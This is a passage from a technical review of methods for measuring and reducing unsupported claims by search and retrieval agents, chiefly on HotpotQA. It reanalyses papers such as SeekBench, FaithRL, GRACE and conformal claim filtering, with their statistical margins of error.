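The evaluator also has to apply the same evidence rule to all the agents and state it. *Lost in the Maze* (2025), a paper on search agents, counts a claim as supported if any of the agent's tool responses backs it. Under this rule, an agent that collects more text has more chances of finding support. Checking every agent against one shared set of documents removes this advantage, but it can count a claim as supported by text the agent never read.

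The same judge should assess all the outputs, and the judge's error rates should be measured separately for each agent because they can differ between agents.

The agents should also write outputs of similar length, or the evaluator should correct for the difference. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of made-up content in conversations, randomly samples a fixed number of claims from each response, so a long response has no more chances to fail than a short one. But a random sample of five claims from a 20-claim explanation has a 75% chance of leaving out the claim that states the answer. An evaluator could avoid this by always checking that claim and sampling the others.

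Abstention rates should be reported with support figures because an agent can improve its support by answering fewer questions. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) filtered claims out of an agent's answers to HotpotQA and two other question sets. Stricter filtering raised the share of fully supported outputs but left more questions unanswered.

Finally, the margin of error has to allow for claims from the same answer being right or wrong together. If each answer has *m* claims and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the variance of the claim-level rate grows by a factor of about

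1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

Suppose 500 answers contain 20 claims each, and 5% of the claims are unsupported. Treating all 10,000 claims as independent gives a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. If claims within the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, the margin is 0.9 points.

Unconfirmed claims can cluster in a small share of the questions. In each of the 18 configurations that *AgenticFinBench* tested, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for between 38% and 93% of the unconfirmed claims. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) allows for such clustering in its tests of agents on HotpotQA by resampling whole questions 2,000 times, which keeps all of an agent's decisions on a question together.

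In other data, the correction makes little difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) rated 95.7% of 12,681 claims from 1,448 conversations as accurate. After correcting for claims from the same conversation, the interval was 95.3% to 96.1%, almost the same as if all the claims had been independent.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal accuracy

In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe Munin, an agent that searches and reads a research group's own collection of papers. They ran it with two language models on 199 questions about scientific literature. Accuracy was 0.869 with Qwen3.6 and 0.874 with Qwen3.8, a difference of one question.

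The p-value was 0.93, so a gap at least this large would be very common if the two versions were equally accurate. But a small test can easily miss a real difference. When Fischer and colleagues reran the Qwen3.8 version on the same day, its accuracy changed by only half a point, but the 95% interval for the change was −5 to +4 points.

The margin depends on how often exactly one of the two agents is right. If that happens on a share *d* of *n* questions, and the agents have about the same accuracy, the 95% margin for the difference is approximately

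1.96 × √(*d*/*n*).

With *d* at 10%, the margin is 4.4 points for 199 questions and 2 points for 1,000. To argue that two agents are equally accurate, an evaluator should decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 3 points, Munin's rerun would fail this test, even though both runs used the same agent.

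### The few comparisons on HotpotQA

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) comes close to making this comparison. It tests Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA, three kinds of search agent trained with rewards for correct answers. One of its scores measures how faithfully an agent's reasoning reflects the text its searches returned. On this measure, a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model scored 0.564 on HotpotQA, and the best model tested, a ReSearch model of the same size, scored 0.586. DeSA's task performance was competitive, but it did worse than the other two on almost all of the paper's faithfulness measures.

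These scores cover the reasoning between searches, so they do not measure the rate of unsupported claims in the output a user reads. The comparison by Liu and colleagues searched the retrieved text for each correct answer but did not check the explanation.

### SeekBench

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, which labels each step an agent takes. SeekBench uses HotpotQA, three other multi-hop datasets and three datasets of simpler questions. The researchers removed ambiguous questions and those that agents could answer without searching.

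Three experts labelled 190 runs containing more than 1,800 steps, with an overall kappa of 0.81. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with them at a kappa of 0.73, and the researchers used it to label another 28,493 runs. For each reasoning step, the model listed the factual statements and looked for a passage that supported each one almost word for word. A step counted as supported only if every statement had such a passage. A step with no factual statements, such as a bare plan, counted as unsupported.

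The researchers compared four trained agents with Qwen2.5-7B, which they tested both with and without worked examples in its prompt. In the table, "good evidence" means that the judge found a search result both clear and sufficient:

| Agent | Answer F1 | Steps supported, given good evidence | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
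| ASearcher | 39.8 | 55% | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 39.3 | 14% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| ReSearch | 38.3 | about 50% | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen with examples | 36.0 | 64% | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0 | about 50% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| Qwen without examples | 33.5 | 64% | 63.1% | 3.0% |

ASearcher and Search-R1 are half a point apart on F1, but ASearcher's steps were supported about four times as often. The F1 scores combine results from all seven datasets, so the F1 gap could be different on HotpotQA alone.

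Shao and colleagues conclude that training agents on correct answers doesn't teach them to base their reasoning on evidence. But the labelling rule could instead explain much of the gap. When the agents summarised what they had found, 63% of Search-R1's steps were supported, compared with 56% of ASearcher's. Only 8% of all Search-R1's steps were supported, so at most about an eighth of its steps can have been summaries. Most of the rest were plans or comments on information it still needed.

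Whether a plan passes can depend on its wording. "I will look up Wood next" fails because it contains no fact, while "The article names Andrew Wood as the singer, so I will look him up next" passes, although both lead to the same search. Search-R1 may simply write more plans of the first kind. To test this, an evaluator could recalculate the rates without the steps that make no factual claim.

One of the paper's examples has a similar problem. The question asks who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. A ReSearch agent found a passage naming Jack Dee as the winner of the first series, in 2001, but wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant and searched again. It then answered "Jack Dee", which matched the reference. The researchers present this as a correct answer reached through unsupported reasoning. But the programme moved to Channel 5 only in 2011, when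 Paddy Doherty won, so the reference answer is wrong and the agent had good reason to hesitate.

The last two columns of the table avoid the problem with plans. They show that ASearcher and Search-R1 behaved differently despite similar F1 scores. Search-R1 answered less often without good evidence, but it also withheld answers more often when it had good evidence. These figures have a different weakness for multi-hop questions, because the judge decided whether a result answered the search query, not the original question. If the question asked for the birthday of Radiohead's singer, a search that returned Thom Yorke's name could count as good evidence before the agent had looked up his birthday.

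The researchers also had one agent write the answer from another's complete record of searches and reasoning. When Search-R1 answered from ASearcher's record, F1 was 0.08 points lower than ASearcher's own. When ASearcher answered from Search-R1's record, F1 was 0.38 points higher than Search-R1's own. The large difference in supported steps therefore had little effect on how accurately the other agent could answer from the record.

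### Similar answers, different supporting sentences

Two versions of the same agent can also have nearly equal answer scores but select different evidence. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Compiled Memory*, built a system that turns an agent's past mistakes and successes into extra instructions in its prompt. They tested it on HotpotQA and supplied ten paragraphs with each question, so the agent did not have to search. Each test had six runs of 500 questions with the original prompt and six with the new one.

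An early version learned only how to derive answers. A later version also learned which supporting sentences to select. The changes with GPT-4o, in percentage points, were:

| | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | +1.28 | +2.35 | +2.13 |
| Later version | +1.21 | +3.17 | +3.16 |

According to the paper's text, however, the early version raised answer F1 but lowered supporting-fact F1. The table is more credible because a fall in supporting-fact F1 would be hard to reconcile with the rise in joint F1. The text may describe an earlier run.

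Rhodes and Kang argue that the extra lessons improved sentence selection without changing the answers. The table makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The gain in supporting-fact F1 over the original prompt was 0.82 points larger for the later version than for the early one, but only 0.29 points of that came from a higher score (63.18, compared with a calculated 62.89 for the early version). The other 0.53 points came from the original prompt scoring lower in the later test.

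The same instructions gave a clearer result with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Answer F1 went from 81.69 to 82.01, while supporting-fact F1 rose from 63.10 to 65.47. The change in answer F1 was not significant (p = 0.22), and the p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.8 points. This is good evidence that any difference in answer F1 is small, which Munin's test with 199 questions did not provide. The interval would be wider if the six runs reused the same questions, because the 3,000 results would then not be independent.

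The higher supporting-fact scores may partly reflect a closer match to the crowd workers' habits, because one learned rule is to select the sentence with the value being compared and skip introductory sentences. The new prompt was also longer, and Rhodes and Kang did not compare it with equally long general advice.

### More accurate answers, or more finished ones?

A rise in accuracy can also look like a rise in support. Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, changed how a model chooses each word, a step called decoding. They tested three methods designed to reduce unsupported or false statements:

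- CAD compares the model's word probabilities with and without the retrieved text, and favours words that the text makes more likely.
- DoLa compares predictions from earlier and later layers of the model.
- DeCoRe compares the model with a copy in which the parts that pick out information from the text are switched off.

The agents followed ReAct, a format in which the model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, and reads the result before continuing. Answer F1 on 500 HotpotQA questions, averaged over three runs, was:

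| Decoding | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 34.7 |
| CAD | 28.5 | 27.0 |
| DoLa | 32.6 | 35.7 |
| DeCoRe | 26.7 | 29.8 |

Murphy and colleagues attribute the gains at least partly to agents following the retrieved text more closely. In their example from 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen had to name the paternal grandfather of Pepin of Herstal. The retrieved passage indicated that the grandfather was Ansegisel's father. Qwen answered "Ansegisel" with standard decoding, but with CAD it went on to search for Ansegisel's father.

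They did not measure an unsupported-claim rate, however, and on HotpotQA finishing more runs was at least as important to CAD's gain. Qwen finished 47.9% of its runs in the required format with standard decoding and 74.5% with CAD. If unfinished runs scored 0, the average F1 of finished runs was 40.7 (19.5/0.479) with standard decoding and 38.3 (28.5/0.745) with CAD. The higher completion rate could therefore account for all of CAD's gain.

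DoLa probably improved the answers too. It finished fewer runs than CAD, so its finished runs must have averaged more than 43.8. This is still only a few points above standard decoding, and the two methods may have finished different questions.

The results for Llama suggest that some of its accuracy came from memory. With standard decoding, its F1 was 39.5 after a single search and 34.7 as an agent, although the agent's searches found the answer more often. Comparing F1 alone would therefore favour the version with less evidence.

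### Munin's two models

Munin gives a more direct comparison of claims, though on scientific papers instead of HotpotQA. Fischer and colleagues used MiniCheck to compare each claim in an answer with the passages that the agent had retrieved for that question. They then averaged the share of supported claims over all answers:

| | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| Abstentions | 6.5% | 7.5% |
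| Mean share of claims supported | 62.7% | 54.0% |
| Answers with every claim supported | 20% | 12% |
| Answers with no claim supported | 3% | 7% |

When the researchers compared the two versions question by question, the difference in supported claims was 8.8 points, with an interval of 3.7 to 13.7. Chance variation between questions is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The interval doesn't account for variation between repeated runs, in which the same model may choose different searches.

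The two versions answered the same questions, had the same judge and ran nearly the same program, which the researchers developed for one more day between the tests. The language model is the most obvious remaining cause of the difference in support. The support averages cover all 199 outputs and so seem to include abstentions, but the abstention rates are too similar to explain much of the difference.

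MiniCheck judged each claim against one passage at a time, which could still explain part of the gap. If Qwen3.8 combined facts from several papers more often, MiniCheck would have rejected more of its sound claims. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that judging claims this way makes all their support figures too low. They argue that the rejected claims typically combine facts rather than invent them, because neither version cited an invented paper from the collection in a separate test. But an agent can cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, so that test doesn't show whether the rejected claims were invented. A better check would be for people to compare a sample of the rejected claims with all the retrieved passages.

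Another test supports the idea that the gap in support depends on what the models read. When both models received five abstracts chosen for them and could not search, their support was almost equal, at 29.0% for Qwen3.6 and 28.2% for Qwen3.8, although their accuracy was 12.6% and 21.1%. Support differed only when each model chose its own reading, but this could reflect either better use of passages or more claims that one passage can support.

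Fischer and colleagues also report that incomplete logs misled them in an earlier evaluation. The logs left out passages from two of the agent's tools, so the judge could not see some of the text the agent had used. As a result, the agent's claims seemed no better supported than those of the version with five fixed abstracts. The researchers got this result in three separate runs, across two models, because every run had the same fault. With complete logs, the agent's share of supported claims was about twice that of the fixed version.

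### How much of the difference is length?

Li and colleagues' evaluation of memory systems on LoCoMo makes length easier to separate from other causes. The same judge checked every system against the same original conversations. The evaluation included NEMORI, SimpleMem, MemR³ and the researchers' own system, QEMem, all of which used Claude Opus 4.5 to answer.

The last column applies the earlier formula for independent claims to each system's average number of claims, *n*. With a share *q* of claims supported, it predicts full support for *q*ⁿ of the outputs:

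| System | Accuracy | Claims per output | Claims supported | Fully supported outputs | Predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEMORI | 80.7% | 4.90 | 91.2% | 62.2% | 64% |
| SimpleMem | 81.2% | 2.38 | 93.3% | 82.3% | 85% |
| MemR³ | 83.8% | 5.75 | 92.5% | 66.4% | 64% |
| QEMem | 91.4% | 2.73 | 89.6% | 77.7% | 74% |

The predictions are all within four points of the measured values, so length and the small differences in claim-level support could explain most of the pattern. If NEMORI had made only 2.38 claims per output, the same formula would predict full support for 80% of its outputs. By this estimate, length accounts for about 16 of the 21 points between NEMORI's predicted score and SimpleMem's.

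QEMem has the lowest share of supported claims but the second-highest share of fully supported outputs. It does worse than MemR³ on the first measure and better on the second. Li and colleagues therefore don't say that QEMem's individual claims are more reliable.

Length is partly a design choice, since QEMem prompts the model to keep its reasoning brief and leave out facts that the question doesn't ask for. Another system might gain much of the same benefit from those instructions without changing how it stores or retrieves memories. But the extra claims still matter to someone who reads the whole output. Li and colleagues found that 14.3% of NEMORI's outputs and 17.7% of MemR³'s contained something that the conversations contradicted, compared with 2.4% for SimpleMem and 4.6% for QEMem.

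The judge was also wrong in nine of 29 disputed cases checked manually, and five of 40 verdicts changed when the researchers reordered the evidence. The comparison between systems may also depend on the model that writes the answers. With Claude Haiku 4.5, SimpleMem's lead over NEMORI in fully supported outputs was about six points instead of 20, though this test covered only 68 questions.

### Unsupported details in a chain of agents

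Some systems pass text between agents before answering, which creates more chances to add unsupported details. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five agents in turn. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and all had the label "not enough info". Each agent received the previous agent's text and had to write a short "verified" summary, but none could look anything up.

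After each stage, a program split the summary into small statements and checked whether the original claim or any available evidence supported them. The researchers ran five chains that each used a single model throughout, and one chain that used five different models. The share of unsupported statements was:

| Stage | Same model throughout, average of five chains | Five different models |
|---|---|---|
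| 1 | 0.207 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.285 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.301 | 0.466 |
| 5 | 0.311 | 0.590 |

In the single-model chains, two-thirds of the final level was present after the first agent, and each later agent added less than the one before. In the mixed chain, most of the increase came at the fourth stage, where Mistral 7B replaced Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral may add more details than the other models, or it may handle the text it received poorly. The order of the models never changed, so the experiment can't separate these explanations or show that mixing models is harmful in general.

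Cao and Dou also tested chains in which each message included the claim's source, evidence, history and a label stating whether it had support. In these chains, the final share of unsupported statements was 0.021 with one model and 0.029 with five models. Over 95% of the final summaries had the same meaning as the original claim, so the agents had probably copied it with little change. Copying a claim keeps agents from adding new details, but it doesn't add support for the claim itself.

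The experiment did not measure answer accuracy, and its agents had no evidence to consult, so its rates don't apply directly to HotpotQA. A fair test on HotpotQA would give a single agent and a chain of agents the same retrieved passages, select questions that both answer correctly, and compare the claims in their final explanations.

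## Can unsupported claims be reduced without losing correct answers?

Developers can delete doubtful claims after a system writes them, train the system to write fewer, or have it abstain when the evidence is insufficient. On HotpotQA, some training methods have improved measures related to support without lowering accuracy. Deleting claims or abstaining usually leaves more questions unanswered.

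### Deleting claims after writing

Conformal filtering scores each claim and deletes those below a threshold. It sets the threshold using questions whose claims are already labeled, to try to keep the share of outputs with an unsupported claim below a chosen level.

In the version tested in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, an agent searches up to three times and writes an answer, which a model then splits into claims. For each passage the agent retrieved, the program multiplies two similarities:

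(similarity of the passage to the search that found it) × (similarity of the passage to the claim).

The claim's score is the highest of these products. To set the threshold, the researchers take *n* labelled questions and find the highest score of any unsupported claim in each output. An output with no unsupported claims gets −∞. They sort these values from lowest to highest and, for a target share *t*, use the value at position

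*k* = (*n* + 1) × *t*, rounded up.

If *k* is larger than *n*, the filter deletes everything.

Suppose there are nine labelled questions. Five outputs have no unsupported claims, and the highest scores of unsupported claims in the other four are 0.30, 0.42, 0.55 and 0.61. A target of 80% gives position 8 and a threshold of 0.55. A target of 90% gives position 9 and a threshold of 0.61. A target of 95% gives position 10, which doesn't exist. With invented scores, the output about Andrew Wood would change as follows:

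| Claim | Score | Supported? | Kept at 80% | Kept at 90% | Kept at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood died days before "Apple" was due out. | 0.72 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wood's former band was Malfunkshun. | 0.58 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wood formed Malfunkshun with his brother Kevin. | 0.50 | No | No | No | No |

At 80%, the filter deletes only the unsupported claim, but at 90% the remaining claim is supported and no longer answers the question. The score also measures similarity rather than support. A claim that Stone Gossard sang for Malfunkshun would closely resemble the article on *Return to Olympus*, which names Wood as the singer.

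The researchers tested the filter on 60 HotpotQA questions. They used 30 to set the threshold and 30 to test it, and repeated this with 100 random splits of the same outputs. The first two columns below give their results for GPT-6 Luna. The other two are approximate, because they come from multiplying the published averages:

| Target | Questions with any claim left | Of those, fully supported | All questions: fully supported and not empty | All questions: fully supported or empty |
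|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 81.40% | 81% | 81% |
| 80% | 97.73% | 82.66% | 81% | 83% |
| 90% | 79.60% | 88.82% | 71% | 91% |
| 92.5% | 67.30% | 91.50% | 62% | 94% |
| 95% | 36.47% | 95.23% | 35% | 98% |

The target applies to the last column, which counts an empty output as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claim, so a system that never answers would score 100%. At the 95% target, about 98% of outputs count as fully supported, but nearly two-thirds of those are empty. The share of questions that get a non-empty, fully supported output falls from 81% to 35%.

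The trade-off was better for Llama 3.1 8B at the 92.5% target. The share of questions with an unsupported claim in the output fell from 29% to about 6%, while the share with a fully supported, non-empty output fell only from 71% to about 66%.

The sharp loss at 95% is partly due to the small sample. With 30 labelled questions, the threshold is the highest value in the list, so one high-scoring unsupported claim can make the filter delete most of the others. With 300 labelled questions, the threshold would be the 15th highest value. The paper doesn't report answer accuracy, so we don't know how often the filter kept the claim that gave the answer.

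### Why a reward for the answer leaves other claims unchecked

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of outputs for each question. An output with reward *r* gets the advantage

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

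Training then applies *A* to every word of that output. Suppose a model answers the Malfunkshun question four times, twice correctly, and receives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right outputs have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training would therefore reinforce the unsupported claim about Kevin in a right output as much as the supported claims, and discourage a correct description of Wood's death in a wrong output.

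Training on answers can still reduce unsupported claims that lead to wrong answers. But the claim about Kevin doesn't affect the answer, so the reward is the same whether or not the model includes it.

### Rewarding attention to the search results

*Beyond Correctness* adds rewards for an agent's reasoning to the usual reward for an exact match. It measures whether

- each search follows from the reasoning before it;
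- the reasoning after a search takes account of the results; and
- the final answer appears in the reasoning just before it.

In one failure of the second kind, the agent had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. A search returned a passage naming Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of the banker Walter Sachs, but the agent wrote that there was no information about her husband.

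To score the second measure, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One researcher labelled 100 examples, and the trained model's labels matched 91 of them (kappa 0.82). But the prompt's only criterion is whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so an agent could summarise a passage correctly, add a claim about Wood's brother, and still pass.

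The third measure checks whether the answer's wording appears in the reasoning. On HotpotQA, Search-R1 scored 77.4% by this method but 46.1% when a model judged whether the reasoning implied the answer. The researchers chose text matching because the model often rejected sound reasoning when the answer was short.

They gave the second and third measures small weights of 0.05 and 0.02, compared with 1 for an exact match. They didn't reward the first because existing agents already scored well on it. The results on HotpotQA were:

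| Model | Exact match | Reasoning takes account of results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7% | 61.4% | 80.3% |
| Added reward for using results | 44.5% | 71.8% | 89.9% |
| Added reward for answer in reasoning | 44.2% | 69.8% | 89.5% |
| Both added rewards | 44.6% | 71.2% | 90.3% |

Reasoning scores rose by about ten points with no sign that accuracy fell. The gain in exact match is too small to be sure of. HotpotQA's development set has 7,405 questions, and if exactly one of two models was right on 15% of them, the margin of error for the difference in their exact match scores would be 0.9 points.

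The timing of the rewards also mattered. In these runs, the researchers rewarded only answers during the first pass through the data, then phased in the other rewards. When they rewarded the use of results from the start, that score rose to 78.6% on HotpotQA, but exact match stayed at 43.7%, the same as Search-R1's. Over seven datasets, exact match averaged 43.3% with the early reward and 44.7% with the delayed one.

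### Rewarding supported steps

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes how training treats individual sentences. Its models read supplied documents and don't search. Llama 3.3 70B checks each sentence of the reasoning against a list of the facts needed for the answer. Training reinforces only the sentences that pass when an output has a positive advantage, and discourages only those that fail when the advantage is negative. The claim about Kevin would therefore not be reinforced, even in an output with the right answer.

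The final answer also has a reward, which depends on how well the model did before training. If *x* was its share of correct outputs and *y* its share of wrong answers, a correct output earns *y*, a wrong answer earns −*x*, and an abstention on an answerable question earns 0. Abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as correct. On an answerable question, guessing pays only if the chance of being right is greater than

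*x* / (*x* + *y*).

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 54.1% of the MuSiQue test questions correctly and 32.8% incorrectly. Those rates would put the break-even point between answering and abstaining at 62%, whereas a reward for right answers alone never favours abstaining.

Gui and colleagues trained on MuSiQue and tested on a version of HotpotQA in which half the questions were unanswerable because a needed document was missing. They compared their method with GRPO, which also rewarded correct abstentions:

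| Model and training | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 70.5% | 24.6% | 4.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 88.1% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FaithRL | 83.9% | 9.8% | 6.3% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 66.2% | 17.7% | 16.1% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 86.8% | 11.1% | 2.1% | 81.6% |
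| Qwen2.5 7B, FaithRL | 79.8% | 8.3% | 11.9% | 92.4% |

Gui and colleagues report that FaithRL reduces "hallucination" and improves correctness on HotpotQA. They use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer, including any answer to an unanswerable question. With Llama, the entire reduction relative to GRPO came from unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, wrong answers stayed at 9.8%, while right answers fell by 4.2 points and abstentions rose by the same amount.

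FaithRL's effect on overall accuracy therefore depends on how many questions are unanswerable. With Llama, it beats GRPO only if more than about 15% of questions are unanswerable, and with Qwen only if more than about 39% are, based on the figures above. Almost all original HotpotQA questions are answerable when the system has both paragraphs, so GRPO would probably score higher on them.

The evidence on whether claims are supported comes from MuSiQue. During training on that dataset, the share of Qwen's reasoning sentences that passed the support check rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. GRPO did not meaningfully raise this share.

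### Rewarding signals inside the model

Having a judge check every sentence during training takes extra computation. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, instead use activity inside the model that writes the answer. Their system has three agents, which plan the query, select from the supplied passages, and write the answer. All three share the reward

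*R* = answer F1 − 0.08 × *H*,

where *H* is a risk score between 0 and 1.

A small network calculates *H* from the language model's attention heads, which pass information between words. The researchers trained the network on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Given one true and one false answer it hadn't seen, the network would give the false one a higher risk score about 76% of the time.

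On HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, Jia and colleagues' full system had an accuracy of 49.34% and an F1 of 48.44. When the reward left out the risk score, accuracy was 47.26% and F1 was 45.96. They measured unsupported claims only on RAGTruth, a dataset for testing whether answers stay within the supplied text. There, 21.24% of the system's answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 31.98% for MMOA-RAG, a similar three-agent system trained on F1 alone.

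Part of the benefit may not depend on detecting false statements. As a control, the researchers shuffled the risk scores between answers during training, so each penalty went to an arbitrary answer. On RAGTruth, F1 was 44.42 with no risk score, 46.21 with shuffled scores and 47.89 with unshuffled scores. About half of the gain in F1 remained after shuffling, although recall fell well below its level with no risk score.

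The network also learned to recognise whether an answer is true, which is different from whether the passages support it. One 2WikiMultiHopQA question asks why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich died. The passages didn't give the cause, and the system replied "not mentioned". The network gave this reply a high risk score, which lowered the reward. The reply also scored zero on F1 because the reference answer was "stroke". The paper presents this as a successful detection of a problematic output, but the penalty discourages the system from abstaining when it lacks evidence.

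### Training a model to abstain

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the decision to answer separately from the answer itself. For each question, the model must either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is insufficient, after which it may still offer a best guess. It receives 0.5 for following the format and another 1 for the right decision. If it correctly decides to answer, it receives more for quoting the right sentences and matching the reference answer.

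The researchers trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary passages and some without. They tested on 500 others, with three retrieved passages each. The passages contained the marked evidence for 296 questions and lacked some or all of it for 204. A judge from DeepSeek marked the outputs, and its percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Right answers, evidence present (of 296) | Insufficiency stated, evidence missing (of 204) | Total (of 500) |
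|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 265 | 124 | 389 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with ARENA | 268 | 79 | 347 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with GRACE | 271 | 135 | 406 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 81 | 182 | 263 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with GRACE | 263 | 91 | 354 |

ARENA is an earlier training method whose rewards don't cover missing evidence. It gave Qwen three more correct answers but 45 fewer correct statements that the evidence was insufficient. GRACE increased both counts, so there was no trade-off between them for Qwen.

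However, the improvement is small. On questions with evidence, exact match rose from 17.57% to 65.20%, but the number of answers the judge marked correct rose by only six, so training mostly taught the model to word its answers like the references. The total rose by 17 questions, or 3.4 points, in a single run. That gain would equal the margin of error if one version succeeded and the other failed on 15% of the questions.

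Llama changed in the opposite way, becoming less cautious. Before training, it declined most questions, including many it had the evidence to answer. With GRACE, Zhao and colleagues more than tripled its correct answers and raised its overall score, but the number of questions on which it failed to warn of missing evidence rose from 22 to 113.

The trade-off was clearer in the earlier study by Sato and colleagues. Training a model on contexts with different amounts of evidence made unsupported answers rarer, but the model's answers matched the references less well than those of a model trained only to answer. An agent can sometimes avoid this trade-off by requesting the missing evidence, as in Bronder's puzzles.

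### Would another judge find the same gains?

*Beyond Correctness* scores its new models' reasoning with the same 14-billion-parameter model that supplied the training reward, so the new models may have learned that judge's weaknesses. The researchers used a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only for the earlier agents, so their claim to have kept training and evaluation separate doesn't apply to the new models' improvement.

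Most of the gain in the score for using search results can occur without training against the judge. The score rose by 8.4 points for the model rewarded only for correct answers and for having the answer in its reasoning, compared with 10.4 points for the model trained with the judge's reward. Other differences from the original Search-R1 training may also have contributed to the gain.

Gui and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to check sentences and mark answers in both training and evaluation, so the rise in supported sentences on MuSiQue may partly reflect what that model tends to accept. Their largest gain on HotpotQA, in abstentions on unanswerable questions, doesn't have this problem because a program identified abstentions by searching for phrases such as "I don't know". The trained Llama model's abstention rate on those questions rose from 64.1% with GRPO to 87.0%.

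Zhao and colleagues used fixed rules for the training reward and a model judge for the evaluation, so their models could not train against the judge. But the judge marked only answers and abstentions and did not check whether the passages supported each claim.

Jia and colleagues judged support with GPT-4o-mini, which was also not used in training. They checked two versions of their system with a second judge, Qwen2.5 7B. The share of answers with an unsupported claim was almost the same under both judges for the Qwen3 version (21.24% and 21.11%), but for the Llama 2 version it was 27.69% with the first judge and 24.12% with the second. That 3.57-point difference is larger than the Llama 2 version's 3.34-point lead over MMOA-RAG. The second judge didn't mark MMOA-RAG's answers, so it is unclear whether the lead would remain.

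The filtering study did no training on support, but GPT-6 Luna both wrote the answers and labelled the claims in them. If it tends to label certain unsupported claims as supported, both the threshold and the test results will be too optimistic.

### Are the outputs only shorter?

Deleting claims at random would also raise the share of fully supported outputs, but it would leave the share of unsupported claims about the same. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, filtering at the 95% target reduced the share of unsupported claims from 12.3% to 2.9% for GPT-6 Luna. By the paper's own labels, the filter therefore removed unsupported claims at a higher rate than supported ones.

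FaithRL encourages shorter reasoning because a sentence can fail the check by stating a fact the answer doesn't need, even if the documents support it. Gui and colleagues give step counts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which they tested models trained on MuSiQue:

| Training | Steps that passed | Steps that failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3,867 | 1,861 | 67.5% |
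| FaithRL | 3,584 | 1,254 | 74.1% |

The number of failed steps fell by about a third, and the number that passed also fell slightly. The share that passed therefore rose only because the model wrote fewer bad steps. In the HotpotQA examples the researchers describe, FaithRL used about three steps and GRPO used more than twice as many. Shorter reasoning still helps a reader if it leaves out unsupported statements, but it doesn't show that the model uses its evidence better.

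Shorter answers could explain the whole RAGTruth result. Jia and colleagues counted an answer as unsupported if any of its claims lacked support. If claims were independent, cutting answers from five claims to three would lower MMOA-RAG's rate from 32% to about 21%, even if each claim remained just as likely to be unsupported. The risk score is only weakly correlated with length (−0.11), but the F1 reward favours short answers because extra words lower precision. Comparing the share of unsupported claims in both systems' answers would show whether individual claims had become more reliable.
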